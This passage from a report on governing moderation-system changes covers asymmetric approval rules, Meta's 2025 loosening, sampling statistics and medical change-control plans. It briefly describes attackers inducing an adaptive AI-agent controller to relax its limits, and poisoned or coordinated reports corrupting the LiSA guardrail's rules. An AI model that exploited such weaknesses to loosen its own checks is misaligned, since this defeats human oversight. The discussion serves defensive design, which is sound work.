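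Even if missed violations are much worse than false positives, that alone doesn't justify a stricter approval process for loosening, because a platform already accounts for the difference in harm when it chooses a threshold. If it counts the difference again by making loosening harder to approve, it will keep the threshold lower than its own estimate of the harms supports. A stricter process needs another justification, such as irreversible mistakes or proposers who tend to exaggerate.

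Missed violations do look harder to undo than wrongful removals. A platform can restore a deleted comment, but it can't make someone forget a threat they received. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove three posts that advocated violence during the UK riots of summer 2024. All three were already online by the time Meta designated the UK a high-risk location.

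Restoring a post doesn't always undo a false removal. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* that on October 17, 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. The coalition's administrators couldn't get back in for several hours. By the time the account returned, people had missed what it would have posted that afternoon. Removals can also destroy evidence. York and McSherry cite a 2020 warning from Human Rights Watch that nobody can know how much potential evidence of serious crimes disappears this way.

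False removals are also easy to overlook, because readers can't see what is missing. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), documents that whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked from Meta showed that the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. Researchers in the region still report excessive removals, according to EFF, and ways to get posts restored have all but collapsed. If few of those users can appeal successfully, a platform that counts successful appeals will underestimate the harm to them.

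The claim that people push harder for loosening is strongest where the system has attackers. Marín and Chaudhary (2026) argue in *Governing What You Cannot Observe* that if a control system for AI agents can relax its own thresholds, an attacker can induce it to relax them, and it will then underestimate the risk. In their design, an automatic controller can tighten its limits or stop the agent, but it can never loosen the limits. They offer a mathematical argument and leave experiments to later work. On a moderation platform, harassers might post thousands of harmless comments that contain a threatening phrase until an adaptive filter stops treating the phrase as a threat.

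A frozen baseline already blocks this attack, because the running system can't change its threshold in either direction. Attackers would instead have to influence the people who approve changes, for example by using coordinated appeals to get a rule loosened. They can also use coordinated false reports to persuade staff to tighten a rule against their targets. Executives may want a rule tightened quickly after a scandal, or loosened because reviewers are expensive. Marín and Chaudhary describe how an adaptive system can become too strict without any attacker. If it has little data about a group of users, it may set strict thresholds for them and block them more often. It then records the blocks as signs of abnormal behavior and keeps the thresholds strict.

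### When settings can move only one way

Automatic tightening combined with slow loosening can make a platform steadily stricter without anyone deciding that it should be. Suppose a platform receives ten proposals to tighten and ten to loosen in a year, all equally well supported and each affecting 300 comments a day. All ten tightenings pass their tests and take effect, but the reviewer has time to approve only four of the loosenings. By the end of the year, the platform removes 1,800 more comments a day than at the start.

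Many of the extra removals would also be mistakes. On the invented platform, 15% of comments that score 0.90 or more are harmless, against 57% of those between 0.80 and 0.90. Below 0.80, the harmless share is probably higher. Automatic tests that contain only known violations won't prevent these mistakes, because every tightening passes them. The tests also need a limit on how many harmless comments a new version may remove.

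Advocates of free expression may want the opposite rule, which would require a stronger case for tightening. EFF said in January 2025 that it generally supports moves that bring more freedom of expression to platforms, whatever their political motivation. The Oversight Board uses a standard based on international human rights law that sets a high bar for restricting speech. By that standard, a platform has to justify removing more content, whereas removing less lifts a restriction.

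Meta adopted a limited version of this during Brazil's 2026 election. President Lula's campaign had accused the company of restricting his accounts and favoring his opponent, but Meta blamed technical errors and denied treating the candidates unequally. Wallace reports that Meta told the electoral court it would have a person review any automatic restriction on a presidential campaign's advertising account within two hours. That commitment covers individual decisions, but a platform could take the same care with settings by requiring a second reviewer for any tightening that affects political speech near an election.

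Supporters of automatic tightening can answer the one-way problem with expiry dates. A tightening takes effect at once but lapses after, say, 14 days unless a named person signs off on it. Returning to the earlier version isn't a new loosening, because a person had already approved that version. Expiry protects users from a forgotten bad rule, but it can end a useful one during an attack if the reviewer is away. Reviewers may also start renewing every change out of habit, so the platform should check how often they let one lapse.

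A system that applies the same checks to every change does not need to tell loosening from tightening. Uber's filter, for example, uses the same acceptance thresholds and independent review for both. This makes tightening slower, which matters most when abuse is spreading.

A platform can also vary the rule by the kind of harm, for example like this:

| Kind of content | Mistake that is hardest to undo | Change that should need more evidence |
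|---|---|---|
| Sexual abuse of children | People copy and share material that stayed up | Loosening |
| Direct threats | The target comes to harm | Loosening |
| Protest and election news | The post comes back after the event | Tightening |
| Footage of possible war crimes | Evidence disappears | Tightening, if the system deletes the footage |
| Mild insults | Neither mistake stands out | The same for both |

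This version has the best support, because what can be undone depends much more on the content than on the direction of the change. It still leaves disputes over content that fits two rows with opposite rules, such as a post that threatens a politician at a protest. The platform can treat such posts as threats, but it should decide that before a case arises, or staff will tend to choose whichever row makes their change easier. A blanket rule against loosening is easier to defend for a narrow system with determined attackers, such as a filter on an AI agent that can move money, than for a platform that carries ordinary conversation.

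### Meta's loosening of 2025 and what followed

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced one of the largest known loosenings of a moderation system. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in a video that the company's filters, which had been scanning for every kind of violation, would now focus on illegal content and the most serious violations. Meta would act on less serious violations only after someone reported them. It would also require much higher confidence before its filters removed anything. He called this a tradeoff and said that Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

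In December 2024 Meta removed millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes, not counting its action against large spam attacks. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes the changes it then made in the United States. Meta loosened moderation by switching off error-prone automated systems while it worked on them, raising thresholds, and in some cases requiring several layers of review before a removal. It also gave other classifiers additional signals to improve their accuracy, which is probably a mixed change. For teenagers, Meta kept searching for the most serious harms and hiding other harmful material, such as bullying, so it already varied its approach by who was at risk.

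Meta reported that by the end of March 2025 it had cut its US enforcement mistakes in half. Reducing mistakes can also let more violating content through, which Meta measures by prevalence, the estimated share of content views that go to violating content. Prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, partly because people shared more of it and partly, Meta said, because of its work to reduce mistakes.

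The next report, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), said that US mistakes had fallen by more than 75% on a weekly basis. It attributed a further rise in violent content on Facebook to the changes that had reduced mistakes, and said Meta had since taken steps against it, such as better enforcement guidance. Later explanations differed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed increases in several categories largely to new training for the reviewers who label the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reported that adjusted detection had brought violent content down again at the end of 2025. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) then attributed a new rise to real-world events.

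| Period | Violent and graphic content on Facebook, share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | Period before the loosening |
| January–March 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| April–June 2025 | Rose again | The changes to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and workflows for reviewers |
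| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The latest figure is about three times the one from before the loosening. The loosening clearly accounts for some of that rise, as Meta itself has said twice, but not all of it, because Meta also changed how it measures. Even before the loosening, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributed a rise in measured violent content to reviewers having learned to label violations more accurately. In March 2026, Meta said it would also begin using AI to help measure prevalence.

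A system that removes less content makes fewer mistakes even if it gets no better at telling violating content from permitted content. On the invented platform, raising the threshold to 0.90 cuts false removals by two-thirds but only halves the share of removals that are wrong, from 30% to 15%. Meta's first global precision figures, for the third quarter of 2025, were above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 they were around 91% and 92%. If 10% to 20% of removals were wrong in late 2024, that share has fallen by roughly half at most, much less than the 75% drop in US mistakes. Removing less content probably explains part of the difference, though the numbers cover different places and periods.

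The change still helped users. If the estimates are right, Meta wrongly removed far fewer American posts, and most kinds of violation didn't become noticeably more common. This is evidence against the fear that any large loosening greatly increases abuse. However, the averages are weak evidence about particular groups. Meta counted mistakes in the United States but apparently measured prevalence across all of Facebook, so a rise among American users alone would look smaller than it was. A rise of 0.01 percentage points in bullying could also be spread across all users or concentrated on a few.

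Outsiders can't work out whether the trade-off was worthwhile either. To repeat the calculation that gave 1.33 for the invented platform, they would need to know the number of false removals avoided and the number of violations left up, but Meta gives the first as a percentage of an unpublished total and the second as a share of views.

In April 2025, in its first rulings to address Meta's January changes, the Oversight Board said that Meta had announced them hastily, outside its regular procedure. Meta had not said publicly what human rights checks, if any, it had done beforehand. The Board asked the company to assess whether relying less on automated detection would affect countries unevenly, especially those with armed conflicts or other crises. It wanted this evidence before the loosening reached everyone, but it wasn't asking for more removal in general, since it left some offensive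 posts up in the same set of rulings.

Meta's next big change was to switch models. By June 2026, LLMs had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, according to Financial Times reporting that Wallace cites, and Meta aimed to automate at least 90% of them in some categories by the end of the year. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarizes what employees told the Guardian in November. They said that some teams had shrunk to half or two-thirds of their former size, and that the AI systems had trouble with nuance, particularly outside English, and took down posts they should have left alone. They also said that users found it harder to get such mistakes corrected.

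Meta replied that its latest tests show the new systems making 13% fewer mistakes than people on average while finding 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true. If 90% of the human reviewers' mistakes were in languages where the LLMs make 20% fewer, and 10% were in languages where they make 50% more, total mistakes would still fall by 13%. The employees can see individual failures but not the overall rate, and Meta's average doesn't show whether moderation got worse for some users. Error rates for each language would largely settle the disagreement.

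A company's own figures from before and after a change can show whether something large and obvious went wrong, but they can't separate the effect of the change from that of news events, new labelling or a bug, such as the one that briefly more than doubled Meta's false positives in late 2025. Meta could have left a random 5% of US users on the old thresholds for three months and compared what the two groups saw in the same weeks. News and labelling would have affected both groups equally. The comparison would be imperfect because posts travel between the groups, but it would measure the thresholds' effect much better than the quarterly figures do. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) repeated the Board's call for independent oversight and enough data to judge how the new systems perform. Meta has given the Board early, confidential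 access to the LLM system, and the Board plans to draw on that in public guidance for the whole industry.

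## How much evidence a change should need

A platform that requires more evidence for loosening than for tightening has to decide how much more. For a threshold change, most of the evidence comes from people who read a random sample of the affected comments and label each one as breaking the rule or not. Before they start, the platform should set the number of comments to label and the result that counts as a pass.

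### How many labels settle one change

On the invented platform, 3,500 comments a day score between 0.80 and 0.90, and 43% of them are violations. Raising the threshold to 0.90 leaves all 3,500 up. If a missed violation and a false removal do equal harm, the change is right when less than half of those comments are violations. The analyst doesn't know the true share and has to estimate it.

Suppose 43% of the analyst's sample are violations. With n labels, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 × √(0.43 × 0.57 / n) on each side of that estimate. An interval built this way contains the true share in 95% of samples.

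| Comments labelled | 95% interval for the share of violations |
|---|---|
| 100 | 33% to 53% |
| 400 | 38% to 48% |
| 1,000 | 40% to 46% |
| 10,000 | 42% to 44% |

With 100 labels, the true share could be above or below 50%, so the analyst can't tell whether the change helps. With 1,000 labels, the whole interval is below 50%. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 labels makes the estimate more precise but leads to the same decision.

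A sample of 400 also looks sufficient in the table, but another sample that size might contain 46% violations by chance, and its interval would then include 50%. If the true share is 43%, the whole interval falls below 50% in about a third of samples of 100, nine in ten samples of 500, and nearly all samples of 1,000.

The 50% limit changes when a missed violation and a false removal do different amounts of harm. If a missed violation does r times as much harm as a false removal, loosening is right when the share of violations is below 1 / (1 + r). With the earlier ratios of 0.5 for mild insults and 3 for threats, the limits are 67% and 25%, so a band with 43% violations is over the limit for threats however many comments people label. With 1,000 labels, the limit falls inside the interval of 40% to 46% only if r is between about 1.2 and 1.5. Two reviewers who set r at 1 and at 2 will therefore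 disagree about the change, and more labels won't resolve their disagreement.

These intervals assume the analyst chose the sample size in advance. An analyst who labels 100 comments a day for up to ten days, and stops on the first day the interval falls below 50%, gets ten chances to pass instead of one. If the true share is exactly 50%, that raises the chance of a wrong pass from about 2.5% to about 10%.

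The intervals also assume that the comments are independent. If the 1,000 comments come from 50 arguments with 20 comments each, and comments in the same argument tend to be alike, they carry less information. With a modest correlation of 0.1 within each argument, they carry about as much information as 345 independent comments, and the interval widens to 38–48%.

### A stricter test for loosening

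A simple asymmetric rule requires stronger evidence for loosening than for tightening. The platform loosens only if the whole interval is below 50%, but it tightens if the estimate alone is above 50%. It samples comments that the system now removes when considering a loosening, and comments that the system now leaves up, such as those that score between 0.70 and 0.80, when considering a tightening.

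With 100 labels, a loosening passes if the sample contains 40 violations or fewer, and a tightening passes if it contains 51 or more.

| True share of violations in the affected comments | Chance that a loosening passes | Chance that a tightening passes |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 54% | 2% |
| 45% | 18% | 13% |
| 50% | 3% | 46% |
| 55% | 0.2% | 82% |
| 60% | Almost none | 97% |

At a true share of 45%, loosening is right but passes only 18% of the time, while tightening passes 82% of the time at a true share of 55%, where it is right by the same margin. A tightening that does slightly more harm than good also passes more often than an equally bad loosening, 13% of the time compared with 0.2%.

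The rule also produces the one-way movement described earlier. If a team tests ten tightenings and ten loosenings that would make no difference on balance, between four and five of the tightenings pass on average, and usually none of the loosenings do.

Larger samples remove most of this imbalance. With 1,000 labels and a true share of 45%, a correct loosening passes 89% of the time and a mistaken tightening less than 0.1% of the time. A platform that wants to be careful about loosening without drifting towards strictness can keep the asymmetric rule and require a large sample for changes in either direction. Where it considers tightening riskier, as it might for protest news, it can swap the two tests.

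The platform should use only r to reflect how much worse one error is than the other, and the confidence level only to set how sure it wants to be, so that it doesn't count the same harm twice.

### Labels for content that stayed up

There are fewer labels for evaluating a change that tightens moderation than for one that loosens it. When the system removes a comment, its author may appeal, and a reviewer then reads it, but nobody has to review a comment that stays up.

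Random sampling is an inefficient way to find missed violations. At a threshold of 0.80, the hypothetical platform leaves up 990,000 comments a day, of which 3,000 are violations, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about three violations. For a threshold change, staff can limit the sample to comments that score between the old and new thresholds. For a new prompt, they first need to run it in shadow mode to find the comments it would newly remove.

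User reports take less work to collect, but they give a distorted estimate. Suppose 30% of the comments scoring between 0.70 and 0.80 are violations, and users report one in five violations and one in 50 harmless comments. Out of 1,000 such comments, users would report 60 violations and 14 harmless comments. Because 81% of the reported comments are violations, lowering the threshold to 0.70 would look like an improvement, even though 70% of the additional comments it removed would be harmless.

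Appeals distort the estimate in the opposite direction. If users appeal the removal of 10% of the harmless comments and 2% of the violations scored between 0.80 and 0.90, 87% of the appeals concern harmless comments, although only 57% of the removals do. Reports and appeals are useful for spotting problems and proposing changes, but the platform needs a random sample of the affected comments to decide on a change.

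### Scoring a rule by its confirmations

Some changes, such as a new written rule for an unusual situation, are supported by only a handful of cases. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to score such rules. The system is a guardrail that allows or refuses each action an AI agent is about to take, such as sharing a client's insurance details with a coworker.

The base guardrail is an LLM that stays fixed. Users report some of its mistakes, and the software stores each case with the corrected answer. At the end of each day, a larger model turns the new reports into at most three general rules, each of which recommends allowing or refusing. For example, one rule allows people in confidential professions to share information that is already public. When a new case arrives, the software looks up similar rules and adds them to the guardrail's prompt only if they have enough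 evidence.

The software counts the cases that confirm a rule (s) and those that contradict it (c). A rule confirmed 50 times without contradiction deserves more trust than a rule confirmed only once, though both have been right every time. To reflect this, Kim and colleagues start by treating every possible accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. They then use the counts to update this to a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution, which narrows as the counts grow. The rule's score is a low quantile of that distribution. For example, if the score is the 10% quantile, the rule's true accuracy has a 90% chance of being higher.

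With s confirmations and no contradictions, the score at the 10% quantile is 0.1 raised to the power 1 / (s + 1). Five confirmations give a score of 0.68, and six give 0.72. A platform could require a score of 0.7 to tighten moderation with a rule that refuses, and 0.9 to loosen it with a rule that allows.

| Contradictions | Confirmations needed for a score of 0.7 | Confirmations needed for a score of 0.9 |
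|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 21 |
| One | 10 | 36 |

A modest difference between the two required scores therefore more than triples the evidence that an allowing rule needs.

Kim and colleagues gave LiSA separate thresholds for the two kinds of rule, but their experiments used 0.55 for both, at the stricter 5% quantile. With those settings, a rule with no contradictions first passes after about five confirmations. The researchers don't claim to have shown that different thresholds control the balance between wrongly allowing and wrongly refusing. In their simulation, the rules that survived often became so well supported that changing the thresholds revealed little.

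The experiments cover the rest of the system, using three sets of test cases, two about privacy and one about harmful requests to agents. The guardrail handled 50 or 60 cases a day for five or ten simulated days, received corrections only for its own mistakes, and was then tested on separate cases. In a second version, the researchers flipped a random 20% of the corrections from "allow" to "refuse" or vice versa. The scores below are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for both answers and has a maximum of 1.

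| Method | Correct reports | 20% of reports flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Base guardrail alone | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Checklist updated from mistakes (AGrail) | 0.857 | 0.832 |
| Similar past cases added to the prompt (Synapse) | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| General rules with no evidence threshold (ReasoningBank) | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |

When reports were correct, removing LiSA's threshold for general rules lowered the score by only 0.003. When 20% of the reports were flipped, removing it lowered the score from 0.917 to 0.854, because one wrong report could become a rule and spoil many later decisions. A threshold on simple accuracy, s / (s + c), scored 0.883 under the same conditions. The evidence requirement was worth having only when the reports were unreliable, as user reports on a social platform usually are.

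Random flips are a mild form of unreliability, however. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be correlated or consistently wrong. If 21 accounts in one group chat all send false confirmations, the formula still treats them as independent. A moderation platform would have to count each coordinated group once, or count only confirmations from its own reviewers.

LiSA also overcounts the evidence for new rules. A new rule starts with one confirmation for every report in that day's batch that has the same answer, even if the report is about a different situation. If six users report mistakes in one day and every correction is "refuse", a new refusing rule starts with six confirmations and can take effect without being tested on a new case. Uber avoids this by excluding the errors that prompted an edit from the tests.

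Most of LiSA's improvement came from a part with no evidence threshold. Where similar cases have different correct answers, the software writes narrow local rules, for which one case of each kind is enough. It always includes these rules in the prompt, along with their counts. Removing them lowered the score from 0.962 to 0.931. A single report can therefore make the guardrail more likely to allow something, which a platform with a strict policy on loosening would not accept.

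A platform that wants to keep its baseline frozen can use the score without automating changes. Rules below the required score would run in shadow mode to collect confirmations, and rules above it would go to a reviewer. LiSA has no shadow mode, so a general rule below the required score gains evidence only if later reports produce a similar rule.

### When many small changes add up

A system can get steadily worse even if each change passes its own test. Suppose the invented platform approves any change that lowers recall by less than one percentage point, and every month someone proposes a useful simplification that reduces it by 0.9 points. After a year, recall has fallen from 70% to 59.2%, and the platform misses 1,080 more violations a day. Every change passed because the team compared it only with the previous version.

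Medical statisticians call this kind of cumulative drift bio-creep. Some drug trials only require a new drug to be not much worse than an existing one. If each approved drug becomes the standard for the next, treatment can get worse without any trial failing. Feng, Emerson and Simon studied the same problem in diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). They considered the risk greater there because a company can change software quickly and often.

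They simulated companies that propose a series of new versions, and measured each version's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of healthy patients (or harmless comments) that the software does not flag. A version was acceptable if it was no more than 0.05 worse on either measure and better on at least one.

In the first simulation, each proposal lowered one of two measures by 0.025 and raised the other by 0.0125, alternating which one fell. Each step is acceptable compared with the one before. But if twenty such steps are approved, each measure loses 0.025 ten times and gains 0.0125 ten times, so both end up 0.125 lower.

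The result depends on which earlier version the test uses. Comparing with the last approved version allows the slow decline. Comparing with the first version prevents that but doesn't protect later improvements. If a new model raises the platform's recall from 70% to 80%, a series of careless changes can lower it to 70% again and still pass, because recall still matches the first version. Comparing with every approved version protects both the starting point and the improvements.

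Errors also accumulate because tests sometimes pass a bad version by luck. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a harmful change, a company that proposes 20 harmful changes has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Feng and colleagues therefore designed two policies that compare each proposal with all approved versions and also limit the total risk.

The first, BAC ("bad approval count"), has an error budget. In the simulations, the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds could not exceed 0.2. A team that tests ten proposals in that window could allow each a 2% chance of wrongly passing. Each test uses part of the budget, and the team gets that part back when the test leaves the window. The second, BABR, also returns some of the budget whenever a version proves better than the previous benchmark, so a company with a record of real improvements can have more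 proposals tested.

The table gives the sensitivity of the approved versions in three simulations. Specificity was nearly the same in each case.

| Approval policy | Proposals slowly get worse: final result | Proposals improve, then fall and rise: final result | Each proposal is much better: average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Compare with the last version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
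| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

Each simple comparison failed in one simulation. Comparing with the last version lost about seven percentage points when proposals slowly got worse, and comparing with the first version lost about five points of the possible gain when quality went up and down. The two policies with error budgets came within about a point of the best result in both simulations.

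The error-budget policies did worst among the testing policies when every proposal was a large improvement, because they took longer to approve the improvements. Approving every proposal immediately averaged 79.0% in that simulation. The gap was wider in another simulation, where the developer simply retrained the model as data accumulated. Approving every version averaged 92.2% sensitivity there, compared with 82.5% under both error-budget policies and 84.0% under comparison with the last version. A platform with a very reliable development team would delay good updates for protection it seldom needs, but it can't know in advance that every proposal will be good.

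Feng and colleagues acknowledge that even these policies can't control errors forever without blocking many useful changes. They suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automated approval of changes in between. A moderation platform could do a similar review every few months by running the current version and all earlier baselines on the same fresh sample.

### When the population changes

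The error guarantees assume that patients, or comments, stay much the same over time. Feng and colleagues also tested their policies under changing conditions. The policies still worked when all versions got better or worse together, because their ranking stayed the same, but failed when the ranking kept changing. A version that looked better during the test was often worse afterwards, and by the end BAC's approved version had a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the original.

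Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposed a method for this situation. It runs several approval strategies side by side, from one that approves every version immediately to one that approves none. Strategies that have recently done well gain influence over which versions make the predictions. The system can also abstain from predicting and incur a fixed penalty instead. On a moderation platform, abstaining would mean sending the comment to a human reviewer.

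The option to abstain makes it possible to guarantee that the average loss stays below the cost of abstaining plus a chosen margin, as long as conditions change by no more than a set amount from one period to the next. In Feng's simulations, the margin was 60% of that cost. If a human review costs 50 cents, this would allow an average loss of up to 80 cents a comment. The guarantee covers only the average over all periods, so the loss in one month could still be much higher.

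Feng ran four simulations, two with stable data and two with changing data. No fixed strategy was best in all four. Repeated statistical tests worked well on stable data but poorly when the data changed each time a new version won approval. The combined method, with 12 strategies to choose from, matched or beat the best fixed strategy in every simulation.

Feng also tried it on two real datasets, one for predicting which intensive care patients would die in hospital and one for predicting star ratings from the text of Yelp reviews from 2008 to 2018. A model trained on Yelp reviews from January 2008 and then locked was off by an average of 0.85 stars at first and 1.15 stars later. Repeated tests gave the best results on Yelp, and the combined method was almost as good.

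The Yelp result is the most relevant to moderation because it concerns how people write. It suggests that a frozen classifier can lose a good deal of accuracy over ten years. In the hospital data, approving every retrained version without a test gave the lowest loss, 0.075, compared with about 0.08 for the combined method. Feng still considered untested approval too risky. A system with weak controls may have a good record only because nobody has yet proposed a bad change.

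Feng's method requires a correct label for every monitored case and the ability to abstain at any volume, and both conditions are hard to meet on a platform. Reviewing the 3,500 comments scored between 0.80 and 0.90 would cost the hypothetical platform $1,750 a day at 50 cents each, but reviewing all one million comments would cost $500,000. The method also changes each version's influence automatically, so a platform with a frozen baseline could use it only to advise the person who approves changes.

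### What medical regulators ask for

The FDA applies some of this statistical work in its guidance on predetermined change control plans, which let manufacturers make planned changes without a new application. It published the final guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

A plan has three parts. The first lists the specific changes. The second, the modification protocol, sets out the data and statistical tests for each change and the results it must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change alone, the effect of one change on another, and the cumulative effect of all the changes. If a change fails its test and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, the manufacturer should record the failure and not make the change.

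The 2024 text recommends comparing each modified device with both the original and the last modified version. This prevents a slow decline below the original level, but it can miss a decline from a higher level reached later, which comparison with every version would detect. Suppose a new model raises a platform's recall from 70% to 80%, and ten later changes each lower it by 0.9 points, leaving it at 71%. Each change is within one point of the version before it, and the last is still above the original, so the two comparisons would miss the decline. The required assessment of cumulative effects might catch it.

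Under US law, a manufacturer can get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change plan, the comparison must use the version from before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, small losses could accumulate from one product to the next.

Most of the guidance consists of recommendations, but an authorized plan has legal force. A manufacturer that departs from the plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can seize such devices or seek a court order. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some modifications still require a new submission, generally including significant changes outside the plan.

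Other countries may move in the same direction. In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). The document recommends criteria that are quantitative, statistically sound, suited to the risk and clinically meaningful. It also recommends keeping every change within the device's original purpose, and notes that revising an authorized plan will probably require a new authorization. It creates no legal duties. Regulators also have not settled how to treat devices built on generative AI. In a discussion paper released the same month, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

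Neither the FDA nor IMDRF sets a standard number of labels or a confidence level for all devices. The manufacturer proposes them and has to defend them. A moderation platform could write a similar plan for its harassment threshold:

| Part of the plan | Example for the invented platform |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Thresholds from 0.75 to 0.90 |
| Data | 1,000 newly labelled comments, drawn at random from those whose outcome would change |
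| Pass mark for loosening | The whole 95% interval is below 50% violations |
| Pass mark for tightening | The estimate is above 50% violations |
| Protection against drift | Total harm is no more than 2% higher than under any approved version, measured on the same comments |
| After a failure | Staff record the result and keep the current threshold |

The head of policy would still sign off on each change. The plan is useful because it stops anyone from choosing the pass mark after seeing the results. An outside regulator approves the device manufacturer's plan, but a platform would approve its own unless it asked an auditor to.

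### Moderation is harder to test than medicine

The drift test in that plan uses total harm because the medical test of acceptability would reject many sensible moderation changes. Raising the threshold to 0.90, for example, reduces total errors but cuts recall by 15 points, so it fails a rule that no measure may fall by more than five points. A platform may legitimately decide that it has been removing too many insults, whereas a hospital rarely decides that it now cares less about missed strokes. The platform can weight the two kinds of error by their harm and compare the totals. If it later changes the weights, it should recalculate the totals for all earlier versions, so that a change of policy doesn't look like a change in quality.

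Unlike tumours, users also respond to changes, and no test before activation can measure that response. If harassers post 500 more violations a day that score between 0.80 and 0.90, violations rise to half of the posts in that band and the benefit of the higher threshold disappears. Feng's simulation in which the data changed after every approval is the closest published test of this problem, and ordinary repeated testing did badly in it. During the 5% stage, too few people may notice the change for their behaviour to shift, so the platform should draw a second sample some weeks after full activation and apply the same pass mark again.

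Moderation labels are also open to dispute. Feng and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with a blood test for cancer. Some patients never get a definite diagnosis, doctors define the disease differently, and the test result can affect what doctors and patients do next. Moderators can at least reread the comment, but they may still disagree about whether it is harassment.

Labelling mistakes can matter more than sample size. Suppose labellers wrongly mark 15% of harmless comments as violations and miss 5% of real violations. A true share of 43% then appears as about 49%. With 1,000 labels, the interval runs from 46% to 52%, so a justified loosening fails. With 100,000 labels, the interval is very narrow but still centred on the wrong number. The platform would do better to have a second person label part of the sample independently, estimate how often labellers make each kind of mistake,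 and correct the result.

Some disagreements come from an unclear rule rather than a mistake. The analyst can then calculate the share of violations twice, counting the disputed comments first as harmless and then as violations. If 38% of the sample are clear violations and another 10% are disputed, the two results are 38% and 48%. With 1,000 labels, the intervals are 35% to 41% and 45% to 51%, so the loosening passes under one reading of the rule and fails under the other. The head of policy has to decide what the rule means before anyone can say whether the threshold should change.

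## Speed: what approval costs and how urgent changes are handled

A moderation system's responsiveness is the time between a new problem appearing and a correct fix going live. A wrong fix doesn't count, even if it goes live within an hour, because the problem continues until someone replaces the fix.

The change from 0.80 to 0.90 shows which stages take time. Its record runs from March 2 to March 17. Suppose the system had been removing too many harmless comments since February 15.

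| Stage | What happens | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Appeals build up until the analyst notices a pattern | 14 |
| Drafting | The analyst writes the proposal | 1 |
| Evidence | The team tests stored cases, runs shadow mode and labels 1,000 comments | 5 |
| Approval | The request waits for the head of policy, who reads it in an afternoon | 3 |
| Rollout | The new threshold applies to 5% of comments for a week, then to all | 7 |

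Approval takes three of the 30 days, so users would still wait about 27 days if the head of policy answered every request within the hour. But the full set of controls (evidence, approval and rollout) takes 15 days, half the delay.

### The price of a day's delay

If the platform is right to loosen its removal threshold from 0.80 to 0.90, it wrongly removes an extra 2,000 harmless comments each day it waits, or 20,000 in ten days. If it is right to tighten the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80, waiting ten days leaves an extra 15,000 violations up.

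Each of those figures counts only one kind of error. Delaying the loosening also keeps 15,000 violations off the platform, so the delay's net effect depends on how the two harms compare.

| Harm of a missed violation, compared with a false removal | Better threshold | Net cost of ten days' delay, counted in false removals |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 0.90 | 12,500 |
| The same | 0.90 | 5,000 |
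| One and a third times as much | Neither | 0 |
| Three times as much | 0.80 | 25,000 |

Delay does the least harm when the two thresholds are about equally good, which is also when reviewers are likely to argue longest. The platform can let such a change wait for more labels. Changes to how it handles threats shouldn't wait as long if a missed threat does three times the harm of a false removal.

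Review also has to prevent enough harm to justify the wait. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 proposals a year, five of them bad, and catches three of the five. Without review, each bad change would run for 30 days before monitoring exposed it. If a bad change does as much harm per day as a good one does good, the reviewer prevents 90 days of harm a year. Each day added to the wait per proposal loses 95 days of benefit a year, one for every good proposal. Review is then worthwhile only if proposals wait less than about a day.

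If bad changes do ten times as much harm per day, the limit rises to more than nine days. The case for slow review therefore depends on rare, very damaging changes. A platform that can identify those in advance can let most others through quickly.

### What language models speed up

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (August 2023) announced that GPT-4 had cut the cycle of policy changes from months to hours. Policy experts wrote a rule and labelled a small set of examples. GPT-4 then labelled the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differed, the experts asked GPT-4 for its reasoning, clarified the rule and tried again.

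This shortens drafting and part of the evidence stage. The announcement gave no measurements to support the claim, and the steps it listed didn't include approval or a trial on live traffic. In the timeline above, cutting drafting and evidence from six days to a few hours would still leave about 24 days.

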